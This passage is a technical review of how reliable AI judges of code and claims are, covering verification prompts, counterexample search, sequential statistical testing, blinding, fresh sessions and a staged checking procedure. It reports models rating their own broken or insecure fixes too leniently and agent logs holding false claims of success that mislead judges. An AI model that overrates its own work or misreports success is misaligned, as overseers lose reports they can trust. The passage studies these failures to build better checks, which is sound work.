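All five judges rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. Asking only for an explanation had a less consistent effect, and two judges rejected slightly fewer.

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, a larger benchmark, it rejected 184 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Its acceptances became rare but very reliable, and its rejections became much weaker evidence that a program was faulty. If a program has a 0.70 probability of being correct, a rejection with the shortest prompt lowers this to about 0.47. A rejection with the longest prompt lowers it only to about 0.67, because GPT-4o rejected 88% of correct programs as well as nearly all faulty ones.

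The judges gave their verdicts before their explanations, so the explanations cannot have caused the extra rejections. The instruction to explain and repair the program seems to have been enough. The longest prompt may also have steered the judges toward "no", since it asked for further work only after that answer.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint. In 48%, the judge falsely claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In another 14%, the judge added a requirement that the task didn't contain. The judges rarely complained about style or speed.

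Judges sometimes correctly rejected a faulty program but misidentified its fault. In their explanations for these rejections under the longest prompt, they described the visible symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases but named the right type of fault in only 38% to 75%, depending on the model and benchmark.

None of these prompts told the judge to refute anything, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a falsification prompt. It does show that a small change in what a judge has to write can make it much more likely to report faults. An explicit instruction to find faults could easily have the same effect.

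### A valid and an invalid counterexample

Counting a refutation only after checking it answers this objection. For a program, that means running the program and comparing its output with the output the judge worked out from the task alone.

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest different value in a list of whole numbers, and that every list contains at least two different values. The candidate sorts the list and returns the item before the last:

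`def second_largest(xs): return sorted(xs)[-2]`

A judge told to find a counterexample might propose any of these:

| Input | Does the task allow it? | Judge's claim | Program's output | Correct output | Is it a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[5, 3, 5]` | Yes | Should return 3 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| `[7]` | No | Should not crash | Crashes | None defined | No |
| `[-1, -2, -3, -4]` | Yes | Should return -3 | -2 | -2 | No |

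The first input proves the program wrong, because 5 appears twice and the second-largest distinct value is 3. The crash on `[7]` is real, but the task rules out lists with only one value. The judge ignored the minus signs when it ranked the negative numbers, so its expected output is wrong and the program's is right.

Running the program isn't enough to catch the two invalid counterexamples, because the program does crash on `[7]` and does return something other than −3 for the negative numbers. The judge also has to check the input against the task's rules and work out the answer separately. It could write a short solution from the task description, such as `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates first. This returns 3 for the first list and −2 for the third. It also crashes on `[7]`, which suggests that the input may be invalid.

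### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen's remedy for false rejections uses a similar principle. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a fix, their filter runs both the program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description.

| Original program | Proposed fix | Filter's response |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to "yes", because the fix was unnecessary |
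| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to "yes", because the fix broke a working program |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps "no", because the fix repaired a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | Returns to the benchmark's tests and lets the judge try again, up to twice |

Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate under the longest prompt fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP, and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs, the smallest benchmark. The rate of wrongly accepted programs rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model on any benchmark.

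These gains depend heavily on the benchmark's tests, which a judge in ordinary use wouldn't have. A correct program in a benchmark passes those tests almost by definition, so the filter works partly by giving the judge the answer. GPT-4o still rejected 40% of correct MBPP programs. The remaining errors probably come from extra tests with wrong expected outputs, or from replies without a usable fix.

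A judge without reference tests can still compare its fix with the original code. Suppose it objects that `second_largest` crashes on `[7]` and adds a line that returns nothing for short lists. Both versions give the same output on every list the task allows, so the objection is irrelevant. If the judge instead removes duplicates, the versions differ on `[5, 3, 5]`, and it only has to work out the correct answer for that list. The judge can miss a real difference if it tries too few inputs, so matching outputs are weaker evidence than a verified counterexample.

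### How often models find real counterexamples

Asking the judge to find a counterexample helps only if it can find one. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark built from 324 wrong programs that people had submitted to Codeforces contests. The model reads the problem and the program, then writes code that prints an input. The input counts as a counterexample if it meets the problem's constraints and the program's output differs from that of a known correct solution.

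The best model, o3-mini, which is now old, found counterexamples for just under 9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, it could probably solve about 49% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it the correct solution raised its success only to 9.3%, so lack of a correct solution was not its main difficulty. The programs were hard to refute because the researchers had removed those that random testing could expose.

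Sinha and colleagues also had models write a random input generator and a slow but simple solution, then search for an input on which this solution and the candidate disagreed. On average, 35% of these searches ended in a false counterexample, and 86% of those came from mistakes in the simple solution. For o3-mini, the search found a real counterexample for 8.3% of programs and a false one, caused by a faulty simple solution, for 32%. About four in five of its counterexamples were therefore false.

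All of REFUTE's programs were wrong, so a judge that rejected one because of a false counterexample would still have reached the right verdict. If a faulty solution produced that counterexample, it would also disagree with a correct program, and the judge would then reject the correct program too.

Newer models have done much better on a different set of programs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) built an agent that studies a contest program, runs it on small inputs and then generates inputs meant to break it. The agent broke 65% of its targets with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51% with GPT-5-Mini. With DeepSeek's reasoning mode off, the rate fell to 24%. These figures aren't directly comparable with REFUTE's, because CodeHacker's targets had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the contest's stricter ones. CodeHacker also counted crashes, timeouts and excessive memory use as successes,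 whereas REFUTE accepted only wrong answers.

CodeHacker uses a separate program to check that each input is allowed, then requires that a verified solution handle the input correctly while the target fails, so it never relies on the model for the expected output. The agent also tests the checking program with illegal inputs and unusual legal ones, and repairs it if it misjudges either. Human experts inspected 600 of the resulting inputs and found them all valid. A judge could test its own input checker in the same way, but it would have to write the reference solution itself.

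These success rates also determine how much a failed search for a counterexample should raise confidence in a program. If a judge would find a counterexample for 9% of wrong programs and never for correct ones, finding none raises the probability that the program is correct from 0.70 to only 0.72. At a success rate of 65%, it raises the probability to 0.87.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested recent GPT models, up to GPT-6 Astra Pro, on 200 open mathematical conjectures drawn at random from new papers. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. Another session of the same model accepted 84% of these proposals, but no expert verified them.

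Many of the counterexamples seem to exploit an unstated assumption in the paper. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with one point. These resemble the list `[7]` in the example above. The prompts told the models to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended, and the first prompt also allowed them to answer "unresolved", but neither instruction prevented the problem. A judge checking code against a loosely worded task could make the same mistake.

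Some researchers have software decide whether a counterexample holds. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains a model to write counterexamples in a formal language that a proof checker can verify. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) instead uses a short Python program for each theorem. The software can still check the wrong statement. *Learning to Disprove* used a model to translate textbook problems into the formal language for its benchmark, and it acknowledges that the benchmark contains inaccuracies.

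### Repeated attempts with a stopping rule

Some claims have no single decisive counterexample. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests such claims with a series of statistical experiments. One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The null hypothesis is that it does not.

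A language model first proposes a measurable consequence of the null hypothesis, such as no link between the activity of ZAP70 and that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. This consequence becomes the null hypothesis of a smaller test. The model sees the names of the available data tables and columns and the results of earlier tests, but not the new data, so it can't choose a test based on whether the data give the result it wants. A second model call discards tests whose null hypothesis doesn't follow from the main one.

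Another agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that it can multiply across tests:

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \quad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

With $\kappa = 1/2$, which fits the paper's example, this becomes $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. A p-value of 1 gives 0.5, which weakens the case for the hypothesis, while a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. POPPER multiplies the e-values and stops when the product reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the maximum allowed false-positive rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 10. If POPPER runs out of tests first, the hypothesis remains unvalidated.

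| Test for ZAP70 | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions with proteins in the pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Effects of variants that alter ZAP70's activity | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.7 |

The paper reports a final product of 30.78, which matches the formula only if the test without a result was treated as having a p-value of 1. The product is above 10, so POPPER rejects the null hypothesis and accepts that ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2.

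The threshold limits false positives because of how e-values behave when the null hypothesis is true. Every p-value between 0 and 1 is then equally likely, and the average e-value is

$$\int_0^1 \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}\, dp = 1$$

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets all of it on a series of fair games. Whenever the gambler stops, the average amount left is at most 1, so the chance of having 10 or more is at most one in ten. The guarantee therefore holds even if the agent stops as soon as the evidence looks good. It fails if a test is irrelevant to the main hypothesis or if the agent calculates a p-value wrongly.

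Huang, Jin and colleagues tested POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on published findings from six fields and on two sets of gene hypotheses. They created false hypotheses by shuffling the data. With a target false positive rate of 10%, POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3% of the false hypotheses on the published findings, and 8.2% and 8.5% on the gene sets. It correctly accepted 64%, 58% and 59% of the real ones. On one of the gene sets, nine human specialists had similar error rates and took almost ten times as long, though the sample was too small to detect modest differences. Without the relevance check, POPPER's false positive rate rose to 34% and 30% on the gene sets. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78% on the set the specialists had tested.

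POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, so it runs experiments to find support for the hypothesis a user wants to validate. It can challenge a judge's verdict only if that verdict is the null hypothesis. For example, if a judge leans toward "this program is wrong", then "wrong" is the null hypothesis, and passed tests are evidence against it.

A pass on the boundary test from the earlier worked example has a likelihood ratio of 3.3, which can serve as an e-value. Multiplying the ratios from two passes gives 10.9, just above the threshold of 10. Only 9% of wrong programs (30% of 30%) would pass twice. With the ordinary test, whose ratio is 1.1, the judge would need 25 passes to reach the threshold.

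This calculation is valid only if the tests are independent, and a single model's tests usually aren't. It also needs the true ratios, which a judge can't safely guess. When Huang, Jin and colleagues let the model estimate the ratios instead of calculating p-values, false positives ranged from 2% to 18% across the three collections, against the same target of 10%.

### Judges with their own verdict

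No study covered here records a tool-using judge's provisional verdict, has the judge try to refute it, and counts how many right and wrong verdicts change. Brown and colleagues' guard instruction applies to a verdict that comes from outside the judge. SkillCheck requires a search for counter-evidence but doesn't test the effect of that search separately.

Jin and Chen's experiment comes closest to asking a judge to refute its verdict, because the judge gives a verdict and the filter then tests it. But the judge doesn't choose the tests or interpret the results. The filter also examines only rejections, so it can't catch faulty programs that the judge accepted. On QuixBugs, Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs when asked only for a verdict.

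A falsification prompt also has to suit the direction of the verdict. A judge that leans toward "correct" can look for an input on which the program fails, and one verified failure shows that the program is incorrect. No single input can prove a program correct, so telling a judge that leans toward "incorrect" to consider the opposite gives it little to do. It can still try to refute its objection by naming an input on which it expects a failure, working out the correct output from the task, and running the program. If the program's output is correct, that objection fails, though the program may still have another fault.

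## Does hiding the answer or the verdict from the checker help?

A judge can't copy an answer it hasn't seen or defer to an opinion it hasn't read, so blinding doesn't depend on the judge following instructions, as a falsification prompt does. A developer can hide four things, each from a different part of the process.

| What the developer hides | From whom | The error this should prevent |
|---|---|---|
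| The candidate | Whoever works out the expected outputs of tests | Taking the candidate's wrong output as the right one |
| The provisional verdict | Whoever writes the search queries | Queries that presuppose the verdict |
| Other people's opinions | The judge | Giving up a correct verdict to agree with someone else |
| The verdict | Whoever reads the results | Excusing results that contradict it |

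The person or model in the middle column is usually another session of the same model, so the developer only has to leave the hidden information out of its prompt. The evidence for the first row is fairly direct, since tests written from the task description alone caught more faults than tests written after reading the code. For the second row, no study covered here hides a judge's verdict from the model that writes the judge's queries. The best-known related method instead hides a draft answer from the model that checks it.

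### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues wanted a model to find false statements in its own answers without any tools. Their method, which Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, has four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
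3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft using the new answers.

In their example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model generates a question about her birthplace, answers "Chicago", and drops her from the final list.

The versions of the method differ in what the model can see during the third step. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in its own prompt, without seeing the draft or its other answers. A further version adds a prompt in which the model compares each answer with the draft and flags contradictions before the rewrite.

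The table gives the results for Llama 65B, now a very old model. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, and the biography score is the percentage of facts that an automatic checker could find support for.

| Version | Wikidata lists, precision | Wikipedia category lists, precision | Questions with several answers, F1 | Biographies, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
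| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | – | – |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | – | – | – | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on every task. On biographies, it added only 2.9 points to the joint version's score. The comparison step, which has access to both the draft and the new answer, added another 7.7, so the largest gain came from a step with nothing hidden. Also hiding the model's other answers, as the factored version does, made little difference. The factored version did worse than the two-step version on the Wikidata lists and about as well on the category lists, but each set had only about 55 questions.

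The method also removed correct answers. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong entries from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of about a third. (Its counts for the category lists, 0.50 right and 0.52 wrong, would give a precision of 0.49, so either they or the reported 0.21 must be mistaken.)

A yes-or-no question such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" can undo the blinding, because it repeats the draft's claim to a model that is not supposed to see it. On the category lists, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever the question stated. A judge should therefore ask what a function should return for an input, without mentioning what the candidate returned.

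Later work keeps the separation but points out that it doesn't add to what the model knows. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, and adds document retrieval. A review, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), agrees and adds that on reasoning tasks, another attempt without outside feedback can introduce new errors. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) builds the separation into training, using examples in which the model's second answer does not depend on its first.

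### Solving the task before reading the answer

A judge can also answer the question itself before it sees the candidate answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eleven judges, all now old. Each judge first answered a question alone. A later prompt showed the judge the candidate answer and the judge's own earlier answer, labeled a "reference answer", and asked whether the candidate was correct.

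With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the share of candidates the judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the judges' F1 scores were 86% to 91% on questions they could answer themselves and only 33% to 55% on the rest. Part of that gap arises because candidates are also more often wrong on harder questions, so a judge that accepts too readily scores lower on them.

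On MMLU Pro, the judge's own answer improved its verdicts only if the judge answered more than about half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues don't expect this threshold to hold on other tasks. They also warn that a judge may reject a correct candidate because it doesn't match the judge's own wrong answer.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple model of why this happens. Without a reference or outside evidence, the judge in effect solves the problem again and accepts the candidate if the two answers match. Let $r$ be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and $k$ the number of possible answers. If its wrong answers are spread evenly and are independent of the candidate's, a match has the likelihood ratio

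$$LR = \frac{r}{(1-r)/(k-1)} = \frac{r\,(k-1)}{1-r}$$

Suppose there are four options and the judge gives the candidate a 0.70 probability of being right. If $r = 0.9$, a match raises this to 0.98 and a mismatch lowers it to 0.19. If $r = 0.5$, a match raises it to 0.875, but a mismatch lowers it only to 0.58. At $r = 0.5$, a judge that rejects every mismatch would reject candidates that are still more likely right than wrong, so it is better to treat a mismatch as a reason to check than as a verdict.

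### Starting a new session

Judges often run in the same conversation that produced the work, or one that already contains their earlier opinions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affected ten models, all now old. In one task, a model wrote a fix for a real software issue and rated how likely the fix was to be correct. It gave the rating in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new session that presented the fix as a proposal from the user.

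In a new session, the model's ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the fix in the next reply and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. The earlier conversation mainly raised the ratings of broken fixes. In another task, it made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure fix. More reasoning did not consistently help.

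Telling a model in a new session that it had written the code usually moved its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The conversation itself caused most of the bias, so deleting a line about authorship is no substitute for starting a new session. The bias was also much weaker when another model had written the code, which is usually the case for a judge. However, a judge does write its own provisional verdict. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier output acts as a commitment, and a written verdict might do the same, but they did not test this.

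Evidence from reviewing is weaker. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score was 28.6% for a review in a new session, 27.1% for a single review in the original session, and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. The single review's score was not significantly lower than the new session's.

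The first version of Song's paper also claimed an advantage over that single review. The second version withdrew the claim after Song found that the new session ranked first in only one of three runs, and that the records of another run could not be verified. Even the new session missed 73% of the errors. The study therefore supports using a new session for a second review, but provides little evidence on whether the first review needs one.

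*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that a model judged an item more leniently when the session began with an exchange in which it had found and repaired an error in a different item. Judging many candidates in one session may cause a similar drift, which a developer can avoid by giving each candidate its own session.

### What a new session still shares

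A new session of the same model doesn't have the earlier conversation, but it has the same knowledge and habits. *QED* (2026) describes the result in a system that writes mathematical proofs. The developers first used separate calls to one model to write and check each proof. The checker didn't see the writer's reasoning but still often missed subtle flaws, and the developers moved to a more independent checker. The paper reports this as experience from development, without a measured comparison.

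*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives the general argument. Let $\alpha$ be the share of claims that are wrong, and $\beta$ the share of those errors that no critic in a group can detect. Let $\delta_m$ be the chance that at least one of $m$ critics flags any other error, and $\rho$ the chance that a flag leads to a repair. The share of claims still wrong after one round is

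$$\alpha\left[\beta + (1-\beta)(1-\rho\,\delta_m)\right]$$

Suppose 20% of claims are wrong, a quarter of those errors fall in a blind spot that all the critics share, and every flagged error is fixed. One critic that catches half of the other errors leaves 12.5% of claims wrong. Three independent critics of this kind leave 6.9%, and adding more cannot bring the figure below 5%.

Sessions of one model are unlikely to be that independent, and starting more of them doesn't shrink $\beta$, but evidence from outside the model can. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can still improve on its own work because the checking session may look up a source, repeat a calculation, compare several attempts that disagree, or concentrate on one claim at a time. Each of these gives the checker something the first session lacked or did not use, and most require the checker to see the work.

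### Reading evidence without the verdict

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a judge that assesses AI agents against a list of criteria and hides the reasoning behind a verdict from the model that checks the evidence. One session searches the agent's log and the final state of its files, then submits claims, each with the location of its evidence. Software checks exact values, so it would reject a claim that an account lookup returned \$200 if the record shows \$250. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the passage. The judge can give a verdict only if the claims that pass these checks support it.

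With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 score of 0.96, and removing the separate call lowered it by 0.03. That comparison removes a whole check, so it doesn't show whether hiding the first session's reasoning mattered. The design also guards only against bias in how evidence is read. A session that leans toward one verdict can still submit only the claims that support that verdict, and the separate call can't detect evidence that was left out.

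Hiding the agent's log from Sauron did much more harm, lowering F1 by 0.15. Some criteria concern actions that the final state may not record. But the log can also mislead a judge, because it contains the agent's own claims of success. When Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in which those claims contradicted the final state, two other judges that received the full log flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Sauron, which checked the log against the state, flagged faulty runs far more often than clean ones.

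### The order of evidence in forensic science

Forensic examiners have a similar problem, because they have to see the suspect's fingerprint to compare it with the one from the crime scene. In linear sequential unmasking, which the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed, the examiner studies the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's material. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should analyze the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting. An expanded version of the procedure also orders the other information an examiner needs, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

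The procedure exists because relevant information can bias an examiner too. According to *Biased and Biasing*, an examiner who starts from the suspect can reason backward. After studying a suspect's clear print, for instance, the examiner may see its features in a smudged print from the scene and count them as a match. In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning, and the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response. For a judge, the candidate corresponds to the suspect's print, and the task description corresponds to the evidence from the scene.

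Much of the evidence concerns the bias itself. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review in which 29 studies from 14 forensic disciplines showed an influence of confirmation bias. These findings justify the concern behind the procedure, but they don't show whether examiners who follow it make fewer mistakes.

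Some critics object that context makes forensic decisions more accurate. In response, *Science, evidence, law, and justice* cites a mathematical analysis by William Thompson, which found that irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it makes examiners more willing to declare a match. This is a convincing argument for withholding irrelevant information, but it doesn't cover relevant information, such as the agent's log in Sauron's case. The forensic procedure delays relevant information instead of withholding it.

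### Blind checkers cannot aim

Hiding the code from a model that is trying to break a program makes the task harder, because the model can't see where the program treats inputs differently or what its author may have overlooked. With only the task description, it has to guess which inputs will cause trouble.

Much of the conflict disappears if one session chooses the inputs and another works out the expected outputs. Seeing the candidate helps in choosing inputs but isn't needed to work out the right outputs. Chain-of-Verification uses a similar division, in which the model reads the draft when it writes its questions but not when it answers them. The division also suits test writing, where seeing faulty code mainly harms the expected outputs.

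Even when the work is split between two sessions, the first may choose easy inputs if it is biased toward the candidate, and the second may misread the task in the same way as the candidate when it works out the outputs. The first session must send only the input, because adding "the program returns 5" would bring back the confirmation bias.

### A staged procedure

The following procedure combines these ideas. It is based on the studies covered here, which tested some of its parts but not the whole sequence.

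Suppose the task gives a list of meetings on one day, each with a start and a later end in whole hours. The program must return the number of hours that at least one meeting covers.

**Stage 1: derive and record.** A session that sees only the task writes test inputs and their expected outputs. The developer stores them where later sessions can't edit them, much as Proof-Before-Preference locks its notes. If the task is ambiguous, the session records that too. It also writes a simple solution, which lists every covered hour once and counts them:

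`len({h for s, e in meetings for h in range(s, e)})`

In stage 2, software runs the candidate on the stored inputs and compares the outputs. No model interprets the results at this stage, so the judge can't excuse a failure.

**Stage 3: reveal the candidate and attack it.** A new session reads the code:

```
def covered(meetings):
    total, last = 0, 0
    for start, end in sorted(meetings):
        total += max(0, end - max(start, last))
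        last = end
    return total
```

The program goes through the meetings in order of start time and uses `last` to avoid counting an hour twice. But `last` moves backward if a short meeting falls inside a longer one, so the program may then count some hours again. Exposing this error takes a third meeting that starts before the long one ends. The session produces such a list without an expected output, which the simple solution from the first stage then computes.

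| Meetings | Chosen | Expected | Candidate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10, 13–15 | Before seeing the code | 3 | 3 |
| 9–11, 10–12 | Before seeing the code | 3 | 3 |
| 9–12, 10–11 | Before seeing the code | 3 | 3 |
| 9–12, 10–11, 11–13 | After seeing the code | 4 | 5 |

The program passes the third test, even though that test already includes a meeting inside another one. Someone working from the task alone could easily stop there. In the last test, the meetings cover the four hours from 9 to 13, but the program counts the hour from 11 to 12 twice.

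The task allows this input, and the hand count agrees with the simple solution, so the judge can accept the failure. If the two counts disagreed, the judge would first have to settle what the task means.

**Stage 4: record a verdict, then reveal other opinions.** The judge writes down "incorrect" and cites the last test before it sees that an earlier reviewer approved the program after several successful tests. It may change its verdict only if it names a check result or a requirement it missed. The reviewer's approval includes neither, so the verdict stands.

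Suppose instead that the session in the third stage had missed the fault and the judge had recorded "correct". If a reviewer then noted that the program counts some hours twice, the judge would have a specific claim to test, and the test would justify changing the verdict. Delaying opinions in this way should keep many of the helpful flips that a judge loses when it ignores opinions. The requirement to give a reason is the weakest part, and requiring a check result that someone else can rerun would be stricter.

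The procedure takes several sessions where an ordinary judge takes one, although the tests from the first stage can be reused for every candidate for the same task. It also requires a task whose correct outputs someone can work out in advance. For an essay or a research summary, the first session can only list the points a good answer should cover, and a judge would have to decide how to treat good points missing from the list.
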